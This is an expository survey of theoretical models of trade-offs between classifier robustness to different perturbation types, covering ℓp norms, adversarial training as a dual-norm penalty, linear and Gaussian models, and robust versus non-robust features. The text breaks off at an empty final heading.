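# Theoretical Models of Trade-offs Between Robustness to Different Kinds of Perturbation

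## What does it mean to be robust to one kind of perturbation rather than another?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. It is robust to a change in the input if the label stays correct after the change. The change might be a faint shift in every pixel, a large alteration of a dozen pixels, a rotation by a few degrees, or a layer of fog. A classifier that is robust to one of these may fail on another, and *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes existing classifiers that had become less robust to one kind of change as they became more robust to another. Theorists try to work out when such a trade-off is unavoidable and when it results only from how people train the classifier. They mostly use very simple mathematical models and mostly have images in mind.

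The standard example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives a list x of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 1. The true label is y. A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes, and the altered picture is x + δ.

### Measuring a change

We can't require a classifier to withstand every perturbation δ, because a large enough δ can turn an image of a cat into an image of a truck. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) therefore starts by fixing a set S of perturbations that the classifier has to withstand, known as the perturbation set or threat model. Usually S contains every δ whose size, measured by a chosen norm, is at most some budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm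 is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

In 3,072 dimensions, these measures give very different sizes for the same change. Shifting every coordinate by 8/255, which the eye barely notices, produces a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, an ℓ2 size of (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of (8/255) × 3072 ≈ 96. The table compares this change with others and with the budgets that *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with images of the same size.

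| Change to a 3,072-coordinate image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate shifted by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
| Twelve coordinates pushed from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| One coordinate shifted by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | about 0.4 | about 5.5 | about 245 |
| Budget in Zhang and Wang | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 |

The faint overall shift just fits within the ℓ∞ budget but is eight times the ℓ1 budget. Changing twelve coordinates from 0 to 1 uses exactly the ℓ1 budget but is about thirty-two times the ℓ∞ budget. At these budgets, none of the three sets contains another.

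Some harmless changes don't fit within a small norm ball. A slight rotation moves every edge in an image, which changes many pixel values by a lot, but a person still sees the same object. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found state-of-the-art models vulnerable to rotations and translations. For these changes, researchers define the perturbation set by a maximum angle and a maximum shift in each direction. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a norm ball is not a complete theory of what looks alike to people.

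### Worst-case error and error under random corruption

The adversarial risk of a classifier f for a perturbation set S is

R(f; S) = E[ max over δ in S of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over inputs. It is the fraction of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts that add up exactly: the clean error, from inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any change, and a boundary error, from inputs that it gets right but that lie within reach of the decision boundary.

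Corruption error is how often a classifier mislabels inputs after a random change, drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes both corruption error and adversarial risk in terms of the error set, the region of input space that the classifier labels wrongly. Adversarial risk depends on how many inputs lie close to that region, and corruption error on how often a randomly corrupted input lands inside it. The two can differ greatly. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained an ordinary network on five animal classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The network kept 81% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise and practically none under a strong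 adversarial attack.

Adversarial training aims at low adversarial risk directly. With θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, a smooth stand-in for the error, the goal is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with an attack called projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point in S and repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss, returning to the nearest point of S whenever a step leaves it. The outer step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. For a deep network, nobody can be sure that the attack has found the true maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk. This bound can be very loose when the gradient carries no useful signal, a failure called gradient masking, in which the model looks robust although it still misclassifies nearby inputs.

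### Common corruptions

Researchers usually measure robustness to non-adversarial damage with ImageNet-C and its smaller companion CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions are three types of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital distortions (contrast, elastic warping, pixelation, JPEG compression). A model's score on one corruption is its error summed over the severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions because they want to measure how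 a model handles damage it wasn't trained on. Laugros and colleagues object that nearly half of the corruptions are noise or blur, while rotations, translations and occlusions are missing, so a method that helps mainly with noise and blur will look better on average than it would on a more balanced list.

### Several perturbation types at once

Given perturbation sets S₁, …, Sₙ, Tramèr and Boneh define two summary measures:

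average risk = (1/n) × [R(f; S₁) + … + R(f; Sₙ)]

union risk = R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

Union risk is always at least as large as average risk. If some change in S₁ causes an error on an input, an adversary who can choose from the whole union can use the same change. The same holds for S₂ and the rest, so union risk is at least as large as each separate risk, and so at least as large as their mean. Any lower bound on average risk that holds for every classifier therefore also holds for union risk.

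An experiment by Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, shows how far apart the two can be. They took CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from Zhang, Xing and colleagues that penalises predictions for changing under attack, and measured accuracy against ℓ∞ changes, against rotations with shifts, and against the worse of the two. Converted into risks, in per cent, their figures are:

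| Training | ℓ∞ risk | Rotation-and-shift risk | Average risk | Union risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 74.1 | 87.0 | 100.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ | 47.0 | 81.5 | 64.2 | 89.5 |
| Against rotation and shift | 100.0 | 18.0 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Against the union | 49.3 | 22.6 | 36.0 | 50.1 |

The rotation specialist has a lower average risk than the ℓ∞ specialist. Under union risk, however, the adversary chooses the type of attack and can fool the rotation specialist on every image. Tramèr and Boneh think average risk shows a trade-off most clearly, but they consider union risk the more natural measure for security.

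An ensemble of the two specialists may be robust to neither type of perturbation, as Tramèr and Boneh point out. Suppose it averages the two models' scores, where a positive score means the right label. If an ℓ∞ attack leaves the ℓ∞ specialist at +1 but lowers the other model's score to −5, the mean is −2 and the ensemble's answer is wrong. An attack of the other type causes the same error by lowering the ℓ∞ specialist's score instead.

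One could instead send each input to the specialist that suits it, but the specialist would have to be chosen using only the attacked input. Zhang and Wang tested this weakness in a mixture of experts, a network whose router chooses one of several specialised branches for each input. Their ℓ∞ attack pushed the router towards the ℓ1 expert while also causing that expert to misclassify the input. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under this attack was 38.2% when they admitted only well-balanced experts and 15.7% when they admitted more specialised ones, even though the change raised accuracy on the standard ℓ∞ test from 42.0% to 47.5%.

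### Transfer, independence and conflict

Robustness to one type of perturbation sometimes transfers to another, and it must when the first set of perturbations contains the second. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, moves each of them by about 2.3/255. Robustness to every ℓ2 change up to 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255, well short of the usual 8/255. Transfer beyond such guarantees has to be tested by experiment. Laugros and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy on perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Their ordinary network scored 0.79 under salt-and-pepper noise, and a copy trained on speckle noise scored 0.96. Results for blurs were similar.

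Two kinds of robustness can also be unrelated. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on ten common perturbations together and then attacked it with adversarial examples built on a different network. It scored 0.73 against the multi-step attack, the same as the ordinary network. They concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent. Their results for adversarial training fit that conclusion less well. It left the mean score over the ten perturbations at 0.85, but this mean hid gains and losses that offset each other. The score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 under Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 under blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 under changed contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 under translation.

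Two types of perturbation conflict when more robustness to one comes with less robustness to the other. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, found a broad example with elastic deformations, which warp an image as if it were printed on rubber. Training against strong deformations generally raised accuracy against them and lowered it against all four other attack types they tried. They needed to test a range of perturbation budgets (ε) to see this. With a single ε per attack, one type can look harder than another simply because somebody chose a larger ε for it.

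In the extreme case, two sets of perturbations are mutually exclusive, meaning that no classifier has a lower average risk than guessing. With two equally common classes, guessing has a risk of one half, which a classifier can achieve by giving the same answer to every input.

### The separate conflict with clean accuracy

A better-known trade-off is between robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in one simple data distribution any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under a small ℓ∞ attack. Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which inputs lie on a line and the labels alternate in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attack can move any point into a strip with the opposite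 label, so its adversarial risk is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

In practice, robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models. On CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The most robust model reached 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on clean images.

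Clean accuracy corresponds to a perturbation set that contains only the zero change, which is also in every ℓp ball. A conflict between ℓ∞ changes and rotations, for example, involves two sets that each contain changes the other lacks. The distinction matters for interpreting results because a loss of clean accuracy also lowers every other accuracy. In the experiment by Rowe and colleagues, the ordinary network had 93.7% clean accuracy and 25.9% under rotations and shifts, while the ℓ∞-trained network had 84.9% and 18.5%. Accuracy under rotations and shifts therefore fell from 28% to 22% of clean accuracy, so the clean loss does not explain the whole drop. However, the ℓ∞ network was a checkpoint from earlier work, and differences in the training recipe may have contributed.

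### Why theorists use linear and Gaussian models

The worst-case perturbation of a linear classifier can be calculated directly. The classifier has a weight vector w and an offset b, and it predicts the label y = ±1 of an input x as the sign of w·x + b. Its margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct. An adversary adds a perturbation δ to x to lower the margin. The largest reduction possible with a δ of norm at most ε is ε‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every coordinate can change by the full ε, so the effects of all the weights add up and the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm. Under the ℓ1 norm, the adversary does best by changing only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

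Gaussian data make the error rate exact as well. Suppose each input is yμ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and b = 0. The margin is then a normal variable with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, and

adversarial risk = Φ( (ε‖w‖∗ − w·μ) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Switching from one norm to another alters only the term ε‖w‖∗, so one can compare perturbation types on the same classifier with pen and paper. For random Gaussian corruption of standard deviation τ, set ε to zero and replace σ by √(σ² + τ²).

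These theoretical models are unrealistic. Deep networks learn their own features and have curved decision boundaries, and photographs do not form two Gaussian clouds. Rotating an image is not the same as adding a vector from a norm ball, so theorists have to replace rotation with something cruder, such as moving a single informative coordinate to another position. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They study these distributions because they hypothesize that current models pick up superficial statistics of real data that share some properties with the toy distributions.

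## Why does adversarial training of a linear model penalise the dual norm of its weights?

The inner maximum in adversarial training is the worst loss that a perturbation can cause on each input. Adversarial training can only approximate it for a deep network, but for a linear model the maximum has an exact formula. Substituting this formula into the training problem leaves an ordinary minimisation over the weights, where the type of perturbation affects the objective only through the dual norm ‖w‖∗.

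### Solving the inner maximum

A perturbation δ changes the margin from m = y(w·x + b) to m + y(w·δ). When ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the largest possible value of w·δ is ε‖w‖∗, and the smallest is −ε‖w‖∗ because −δ is allowed whenever δ is. The lowest possible margin is therefore m − ε‖w‖∗ for either label.

A loss ℓ that falls as the margin rises takes its largest value where the margin is smallest, so

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = ℓ(m − ε‖w‖∗).

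This holds for any data. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−m)), becomes

ln(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖∗)).

In regression the model predicts a number x·θ, and errors in both directions count. The adversary pushes the prediction further away on whichever side of the target it already lies, which adds ε‖θ‖∗ to the absolute residual. The squared loss therefore becomes

(|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖∗)²,

as Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) show in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. They also prove a general version: for any convex loss, the worst case lies at one of the two extreme scores, x·θ + ε‖θ‖∗ or x·θ − ε‖θ‖∗. The training problem stays convex, so standard solvers can handle it. Theorists start from the same closed form when they analyse Gaussian data with spurious features or derive exact results for very large problems.

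### A penalty inside the loss

Ordinary regularisation minimises the average loss plus λ‖w‖, with the strength λ chosen beforehand. Adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss, so the norm's effect on each input depends on how well the model already classifies that input. The table shows this for the logistic loss when ε‖w‖∗ = 1.

| Margin before the attack | Loss before | Loss after | Increase |
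|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 6.002 | 0.996 |

Adversarial training adds almost nothing to the loss on an input that the model classifies with a large margin, and nearly the full ε‖w‖∗ on a badly misclassified input. An ordinary penalty would add the same amount in all three rows.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, turned this into a pair of bounds. If R(w) is the average logistic loss on unaltered inputs and e(w) is the clean error rate, the adversarial objective lies between

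R(w) + (ε/2) e(w) ‖w‖∗ and R(w) + ε‖w‖∗.

The upper bound holds because the logistic loss never rises faster than the margin falls, and the lower bound holds because the loss rises at least half as fast as the margin falls on a misclassified input. For a classifier with a 10% error rate, the bounds allow an effective penalty between 5% and 100% of ε‖w‖∗. If the classifier makes no errors, the lower bound contains no penalty.

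For the squared loss one can multiply out the bracket. With r for the residual, the average over the training set is

mean of r² + 2ε‖θ‖∗ × (mean of |r|) + ε²‖θ‖∗².

The middle term is a dual-norm penalty whose strength is proportional to the mean absolute residual. Noisier data leave larger residuals, which strengthen the penalty even when ε is fixed. The lasso, which is least squares plus the penalty λ‖θ‖₁, needs a λ proportional to the noise level for its usual error guarantee. Ribeiro and colleagues proved a comparable guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training in which the required ε does not depend on the noise level. On genetic data from wheat, adversarial training with ε chosen this way performed about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

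### When the penalty can leave the loss

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), plus a norm of its weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that its penalty is exactly the damage an adversary can do under two conditions. No linear classifier may separate the training data perfectly, and the adversary must have a single budget c for the whole training set, so that the sizes of all the perturbations sum to at most c. The largest total hinge loss is then

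(sum over i of max(1 − mᵢ, 0)) + c‖w‖∗.

Because the data are not separable, every choice of w and b leaves some input on the wrong side of the boundary. Reducing the margin on that input by one unit raises the hinge loss by one unit, so an adversary who uses the whole budget there raises the loss by c‖w‖∗. Dividing the budget among several inputs can't raise it more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls.

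In adversarial training, by contrast, every input has its own budget ε. Each input with a margin of 1 or less adds ε‖w‖∗ to the loss, while an input with a margin above 1 + ε‖w‖∗ adds nothing. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic for noise that isn't malicious, because they allow the worst disturbance on every input at once.

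On separable data, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the adversarial loss, even with a shared budget. Suppose all training inputs have a margin of at least 3 and c‖w‖∗ = 1. The adversary can't lower any margin below 2, so the hinge loss stays at zero, but the penalised objective equals 1.

The lasso has a similar interpretation. In *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor write the training inputs as a matrix X, with one row per sample and one column per feature, and let the adversary change column i by a vector of ℓ2 length at most cᵢ. The worst residual vector then has length

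‖y − Xθ‖₂ + (sum over i of cᵢ|θᵢ|).

By the triangle inequality, it can't be longer. The adversary reaches this length by pointing the change in every column along the residual. When all the cᵢ are equal, minimising this expression gives the same solutions as the lasso, but the corresponding λ differs from cᵢ because the lasso squares the residual length.

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) compares the lasso's adversary with the one in adversarial training. The lasso's adversary has a budget for each feature and can divide it among the samples, whereas the adversary in adversarial training has a budget for each sample and can divide it among the features. The two problems usually have different solutions, but the solutions can be very close. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, ℓ∞ adversarial training and the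 lasso produced almost the same coefficients as the regularisation strength varied.

The expanded squared loss explains the resemblance. Suppose all targets are positive, every feature has mean zero, and the weights are small enough that every prediction stays below its target. The absolute residuals are then yᵢ − xᵢ·θ, and their mean equals the mean of the targets for any such θ, so the strength of the penalty no longer depends on the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, ℓ∞ adversarial training gives a lasso solution for some λ. Similarly, ℓ2 adversarial training matches ridge regression, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm.

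### When the model fits the data perfectly

With more weights than data points, many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly. Every residual is zero for these fits, so the adversarial squared loss reduces to ε²‖θ‖∗² and is lowest for the fit with the smallest dual norm. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that this fit also minimises the loss over all weight vectors for every ε up to a positive threshold computable from the data. By contrast, ridge regression and the lasso approach their minimum-norm fits only as λ shrinks to zero.

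A single data point shows why the change at the threshold is sudden. Let x have ℓ2 length 1, let y = 1, and write θ = αx. Under ℓ2 attack, the square root of the loss is

|1 − α| + ε|α|.

If ε is below 1, this falls all the way from α = 0 to α = 1, so the best model fits the point exactly. If ε is above 1, it rises from α = 0, so the best model always predicts zero. In a simulation with 60 data points and 200 features, the training error also changed abruptly at the theorem's threshold.

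Choosing weights with a small norm only helps against attacks measured in the dual of that norm. Among linear models that fit the training data perfectly, take the one whose weights have the smallest ℓ2 norm. Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the damage an ℓ∞ attack does to this model grows with the square root of the number of features.

Suppose that, in classification, some w classifies every training input correctly even after the worst perturbation. Doubling w doubles every margin, so scaling w up brings the adversarial logistic loss as close to zero as one likes, but no finite w reaches zero. The objective alone then doesn't determine the direction of w, which also depends on the training algorithm through what is called its implicit bias.

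Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, determined the direction for ℓ∞ attacks and plain gradient descent. With any constant step size, the weights turn towards the direction that maximises

(minimum over i of yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) − ε‖w‖₁, subject to ‖w‖₂ = 1.

The ℓ1 norm comes from the attack and the ℓ2 norm from gradient descent, so the trained classifier is generally not the one that withstands the largest ℓ∞ perturbation. That classifier would maximise the smallest margin divided by ‖w‖₁.

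One of their examples has only two training inputs, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with a positive label, and ε = 1/4. Ordinary gradient descent turns towards the direction (2, 1), while adversarial training turns towards (1, 0). The adversary can reduce the first input's second coordinate to zero, so a weight on that coordinate doesn't increase the smallest margin.

Convergence is very slow. After t steps, the distance from the final direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, an expression that equals about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice show on this example that no better rate is possible in general. The loss can also fall slowly. For any large enough number of steps T, they construct a single training input, with about 16T⁴ coordinates, on which the loss after T steps still exceeds a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. This happens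 because the ℓ1 norm has a kink at zero, and weights that should settle there keep jumping across it. By contrast, for ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a step size suited to T brings the loss down to roughly 1/T². All these results on adversarial training assume that a linear classifier can withstand the attack on every training input, which is false once ε is too large.

### How the norms conflict

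Solving m − ε‖w‖∗ = 0 for ε gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, m/‖w‖∗. Two classifiers with the same margin m can therefore withstand perturbations of very different sizes.

In this example, the input x has 100 coordinates. The first is 1 and the other 99 are each 1/11. The opposite class is at −x, and the offset b is zero. One classifier gives every coordinate a weight of 0.1. Another gives the first coordinate a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Both classifiers have a margin of 1 on x and a weight vector with an ℓ2 norm of 1. The table also includes a compromise between the two, with weights proportional to x.

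| Weights | Largest ℓ∞ change withstood | Largest ℓ2 change withstood | Largest ℓ1 change withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every coordinate | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 on the first coordinate only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to x | 0.18 | 1.35 | 1.82 |

The single weight ignores changes in 99 of the coordinates, so it is hard to defeat with small changes everywhere. But changing the other coordinate by 1 defeats it, whereas defeating the even weights takes a total change ten times as large. Each row of the table also has the best possible value in one column, because no linear classifier without an offset can withstand an ℓ∞ change above 1 on this input, an ℓ2 change above 1.35 or an ℓ1 change above 10.

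Whether one classifier can meet both requirements depends on the budgets. If both budgets are 0.5, the single weight is enough. If the ℓ∞ budget is 0.2 and the ℓ1 budget is 2, no weights work. With a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and t on each of the others, t must be at most 0.074 to meet the ℓ∞ requirement and at least 0.111 to meet the ℓ1 requirement. Giving the other 99 coordinates different weights doesn't help, since they all have the same value.

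*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proposes setting the budgets so that the typical change per pixel is the same for every norm. The ℓp budget is then the ℓ∞ budget multiplied by d^(1/p), where d is the number of coordinates. In 100 dimensions, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 1 and an ℓ1 budget of 10. These are exactly the even classifier's limits, so on this scale it is equally robust to all three norms, while the single-weight classifier fails badly under ℓ1.

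The dual norms also explain why training against one type of attack leads towards one of these classifiers. Training against ℓ∞ changes penalises the ℓ1 norm. This penalty grows at the same rate for every weight, however small, so a weight stays at zero unless it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The result is often sparse, with many weights exactly zero. Training against ℓ1 changes penalises the ℓ∞ norm, which depends only on the largest weight. The others can grow to the same size without increasing the penalty, and many do.

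A linear classifier can have high clean accuracy even when its weights have a large ℓ1 norm. Suggala and colleagues analyse Gaussian classes that differ in only a few coordinates, and a classifier that also gives tiny weights to the irrelevant coordinates. Suppose the class means lie at distance 3 from the origin, the noise has standard deviation 1, and each of 10,000 irrelevant coordinates has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The formula for Gaussian data gives a clean error of 0.22%, compared with 0.13% without the extra weights. However, the extra weights have an ℓ1 norm of 100, so an ℓ∞ change of 0.18 in the irrelevant coordinates raises the error to 99.8%.

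Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, compared penalty norms on security problems. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, so the natural attack is sparse and the theory recommends an ℓ∞ penalty. They trained support vector machines with five penalties to detect spam from the presence of 200 terms and malicious PDF files from the counts of 114 keywords. Under sparse attacks, performance fell most slowly with the ℓ∞ penalty on both tasks.

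Even weights have a cost, because a sparse classifier needs less memory and computing time and is easier to interpret. Demontis and colleagues therefore propose the penalty

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between sparsity and security. It gave much sparser weights and still reasonable security. They measure how even the weights are by E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞), which equals 1 when all weights have the same absolute value and 1/d when only one is non-zero. The same quantity describes the conflict in the example above: the largest ℓ1 change that a linear classifier withstands is d × E times the largest ℓ∞ change.

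On the PDF files, though, E did not predict security well. The classifier with the mixed penalty had less even weights than the standard support vector machine but resisted the attack better. An attacker can add keywords to a PDF file but can't easily remove them without breaking it, and adding a keyword helps only if its weight makes the classifier less likely to label the file malicious. The dual-norm formula assumes that the adversary can increase or decrease each feature, so for these files it penalises weights that the attacker can't exploit.

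### What carries over to nonlinear models

A differentiable network looks linear if one examines a small enough neighbourhood of an input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this to show that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss L by

ε‖∇L‖∗,

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs then amounts, for small ε, to adding a penalty of half this size. In a linear classifier the score has the same gradient, w, everywhere. In a network the gradient varies from input to input, so the penalty acts on the network's local slope rather than on its weights directly.

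They also explain why ℓ∞ attacks work so well on large images. Standard initialisation gives each of a neuron's d inputs a random weight of about 1/√d, so the ℓ1 norm of these weights is about √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of networks, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows at the same rate at the start of training. An untrained network is therefore closer to the classifier with even weights than to the one with a single weight. In their experiments, the growth persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, though stronger regularisation reduced it.

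The approximation fails when the gradient changes within reach of the attack. If the loss is flat at x but rises steeply a distance of 0.01 away, the gradient at x is zero, yet an attack of size 0.02 succeeds. This is one way gradient masking arises. Suggala and colleagues give an upper bound for the logistic loss that avoids the problem by using the largest gradient norm in the ball around x, but finding that maximum is generally no easier than finding the worst perturbation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated for the barely visible perturbations they studied. In their experiments, training against one norm also gave some protection against others, so the conflict in the linear example may be weaker in a network.

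Kernel methods allow an exact formula, but for a different adversary. They map each input to a vector φ(x) in a space with many, perhaps infinitely many, dimensions and fit a linear model f there. If the adversary can move φ(x) by a distance of up to ε, the squared loss becomes

(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)²,

as Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) show in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*. A real adversary changes x instead, and most small movements of φ(x) correspond to no input at all. The formula is therefore only an upper bound on the damage from changes to x that move φ(x) by at most ε. The kernel determines which changes these include. A Gaussian kernel, which compares inputs by their ℓ2 distance, gives protection against an ℓ2 ball, and a Laplacian kernel, which uses the ℓ1 distance, gives protection against an ℓ1 ball.

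For classifiers of any shape there are no weights to penalise, and the length of the decision boundary takes their place. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, build on a theorem for two classes and the plain error rate, which rewrites adversarial risk as

clean error + ε × TV,

where TV stands for a "nonlocal total variation". The product ε × TV is the probability that an input gets the right label but lies within ε of the boundary, which is the boundary error of Zhang and colleagues. These inputs form a strip along the boundary, so dividing their probability by ε gives roughly the length of the boundary, weighted by how densely the data lie around it. As ε goes to zero, TV converges to a weighted length of this kind. At larger ε the strips along neighbouring stretches of boundary can overlap, and TV no longer adds up like a length. The theorem also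 concerns the best classifier of any shape, whereas a network has a fixed architecture and trains on a smooth loss.

The width of the strip also depends on the dual norm. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to a flat boundary, the strip has a Euclidean width of ε‖n‖∗ on each side. For ℓ∞ attacks in 100 dimensions, that width is ε if n points along one coordinate axis and 10ε if n makes equal angles with all of them.

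## Which features are robust, and why does the answer depend on the perturbation?

A linear classifier resists ℓ∞ changes well if it puts all its weight on one coordinate, and resists ℓ1 changes well if it spreads its weight evenly across coordinates. Which of these classifiers is accurate depends on the data, because information about the label can be concentrated in one strong coordinate or spread across thousands of weak ones.

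### One strong coordinate and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved their trade-off between accuracy and robustness on a distribution with both robust and non-robust features. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One coordinate, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1. Tramèr and Boneh set η = α/√d for a constant α, so as d grows, each of these d coordinates becomes less informative about y, but together they stay just as informative.

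With p₀ = 0.95, α = 3 and d = 10,000, η is 0.03. A single weak coordinate has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ and one that uses only the sign of the sum.

| Attack | Accuracy using x₀ | Accuracy using the sum |
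|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.87% |
| ℓ∞ change of 0.06 | 95% | 0.13% |
| ℓ2 change of 2 | 0% | 84.1% |
| ℓ1 change of 2 | 0% | 99.86% |

The ℓ∞ adversary shifts every weak coordinate by 0.06, twice its mean, which moves their sum from around 300 to around −300. It can lower x₀ only from 1 to 0.94. The ℓ1 adversary can change x₀ from 1 to −1, but the same budget lowers the sum by only 2.

Reversing x₀ takes a change of size 2 in every norm. Shifting all the weak coordinates by 2η takes an ℓp change of size 2α × d^(1/p − 1/2), which is 600 for ℓ1, 6 for ℓ2 and 0.06 for ℓ∞. As d grows, the required change grows without limit if p is below 2 and shrinks to zero if p is above 2. A feature is therefore robust only relative to a perturbation set. Tramèr and Boneh use this observation to prove that no classifier can do well against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes on this distribution.

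Training determines which of the two features a classifier uses. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for α of at least 4 and p₀ of at most 0.975, an ordinary support vector machine exceeds 99% clean accuracy but falls below 1% under an ℓ∞ attack of 2η. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p₀ with or without the attack. The classifier switches features because of the dual-norm penalty. A weight w on a weak coordinate adds wη to the average margin, but an ℓ∞ attack of 2η subtracts 2wη, so under attack the weight lowers the average margin by wη.

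*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the example above, an attacked input typically has weak coordinates that sum to −300y. Someone who knew the distribution exactly would then put the odds against the original label at more than a million to one, even if x₀ still indicated it, so by that standard a classifier is right to change its answer. The theorem applies only if something outside the distribution, such as human judgement, keeps the label fixed during the attack. It may also have little bearing on photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that in standard test sets, images from different classes are so rarely close together that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

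### Useful and robustly useful features

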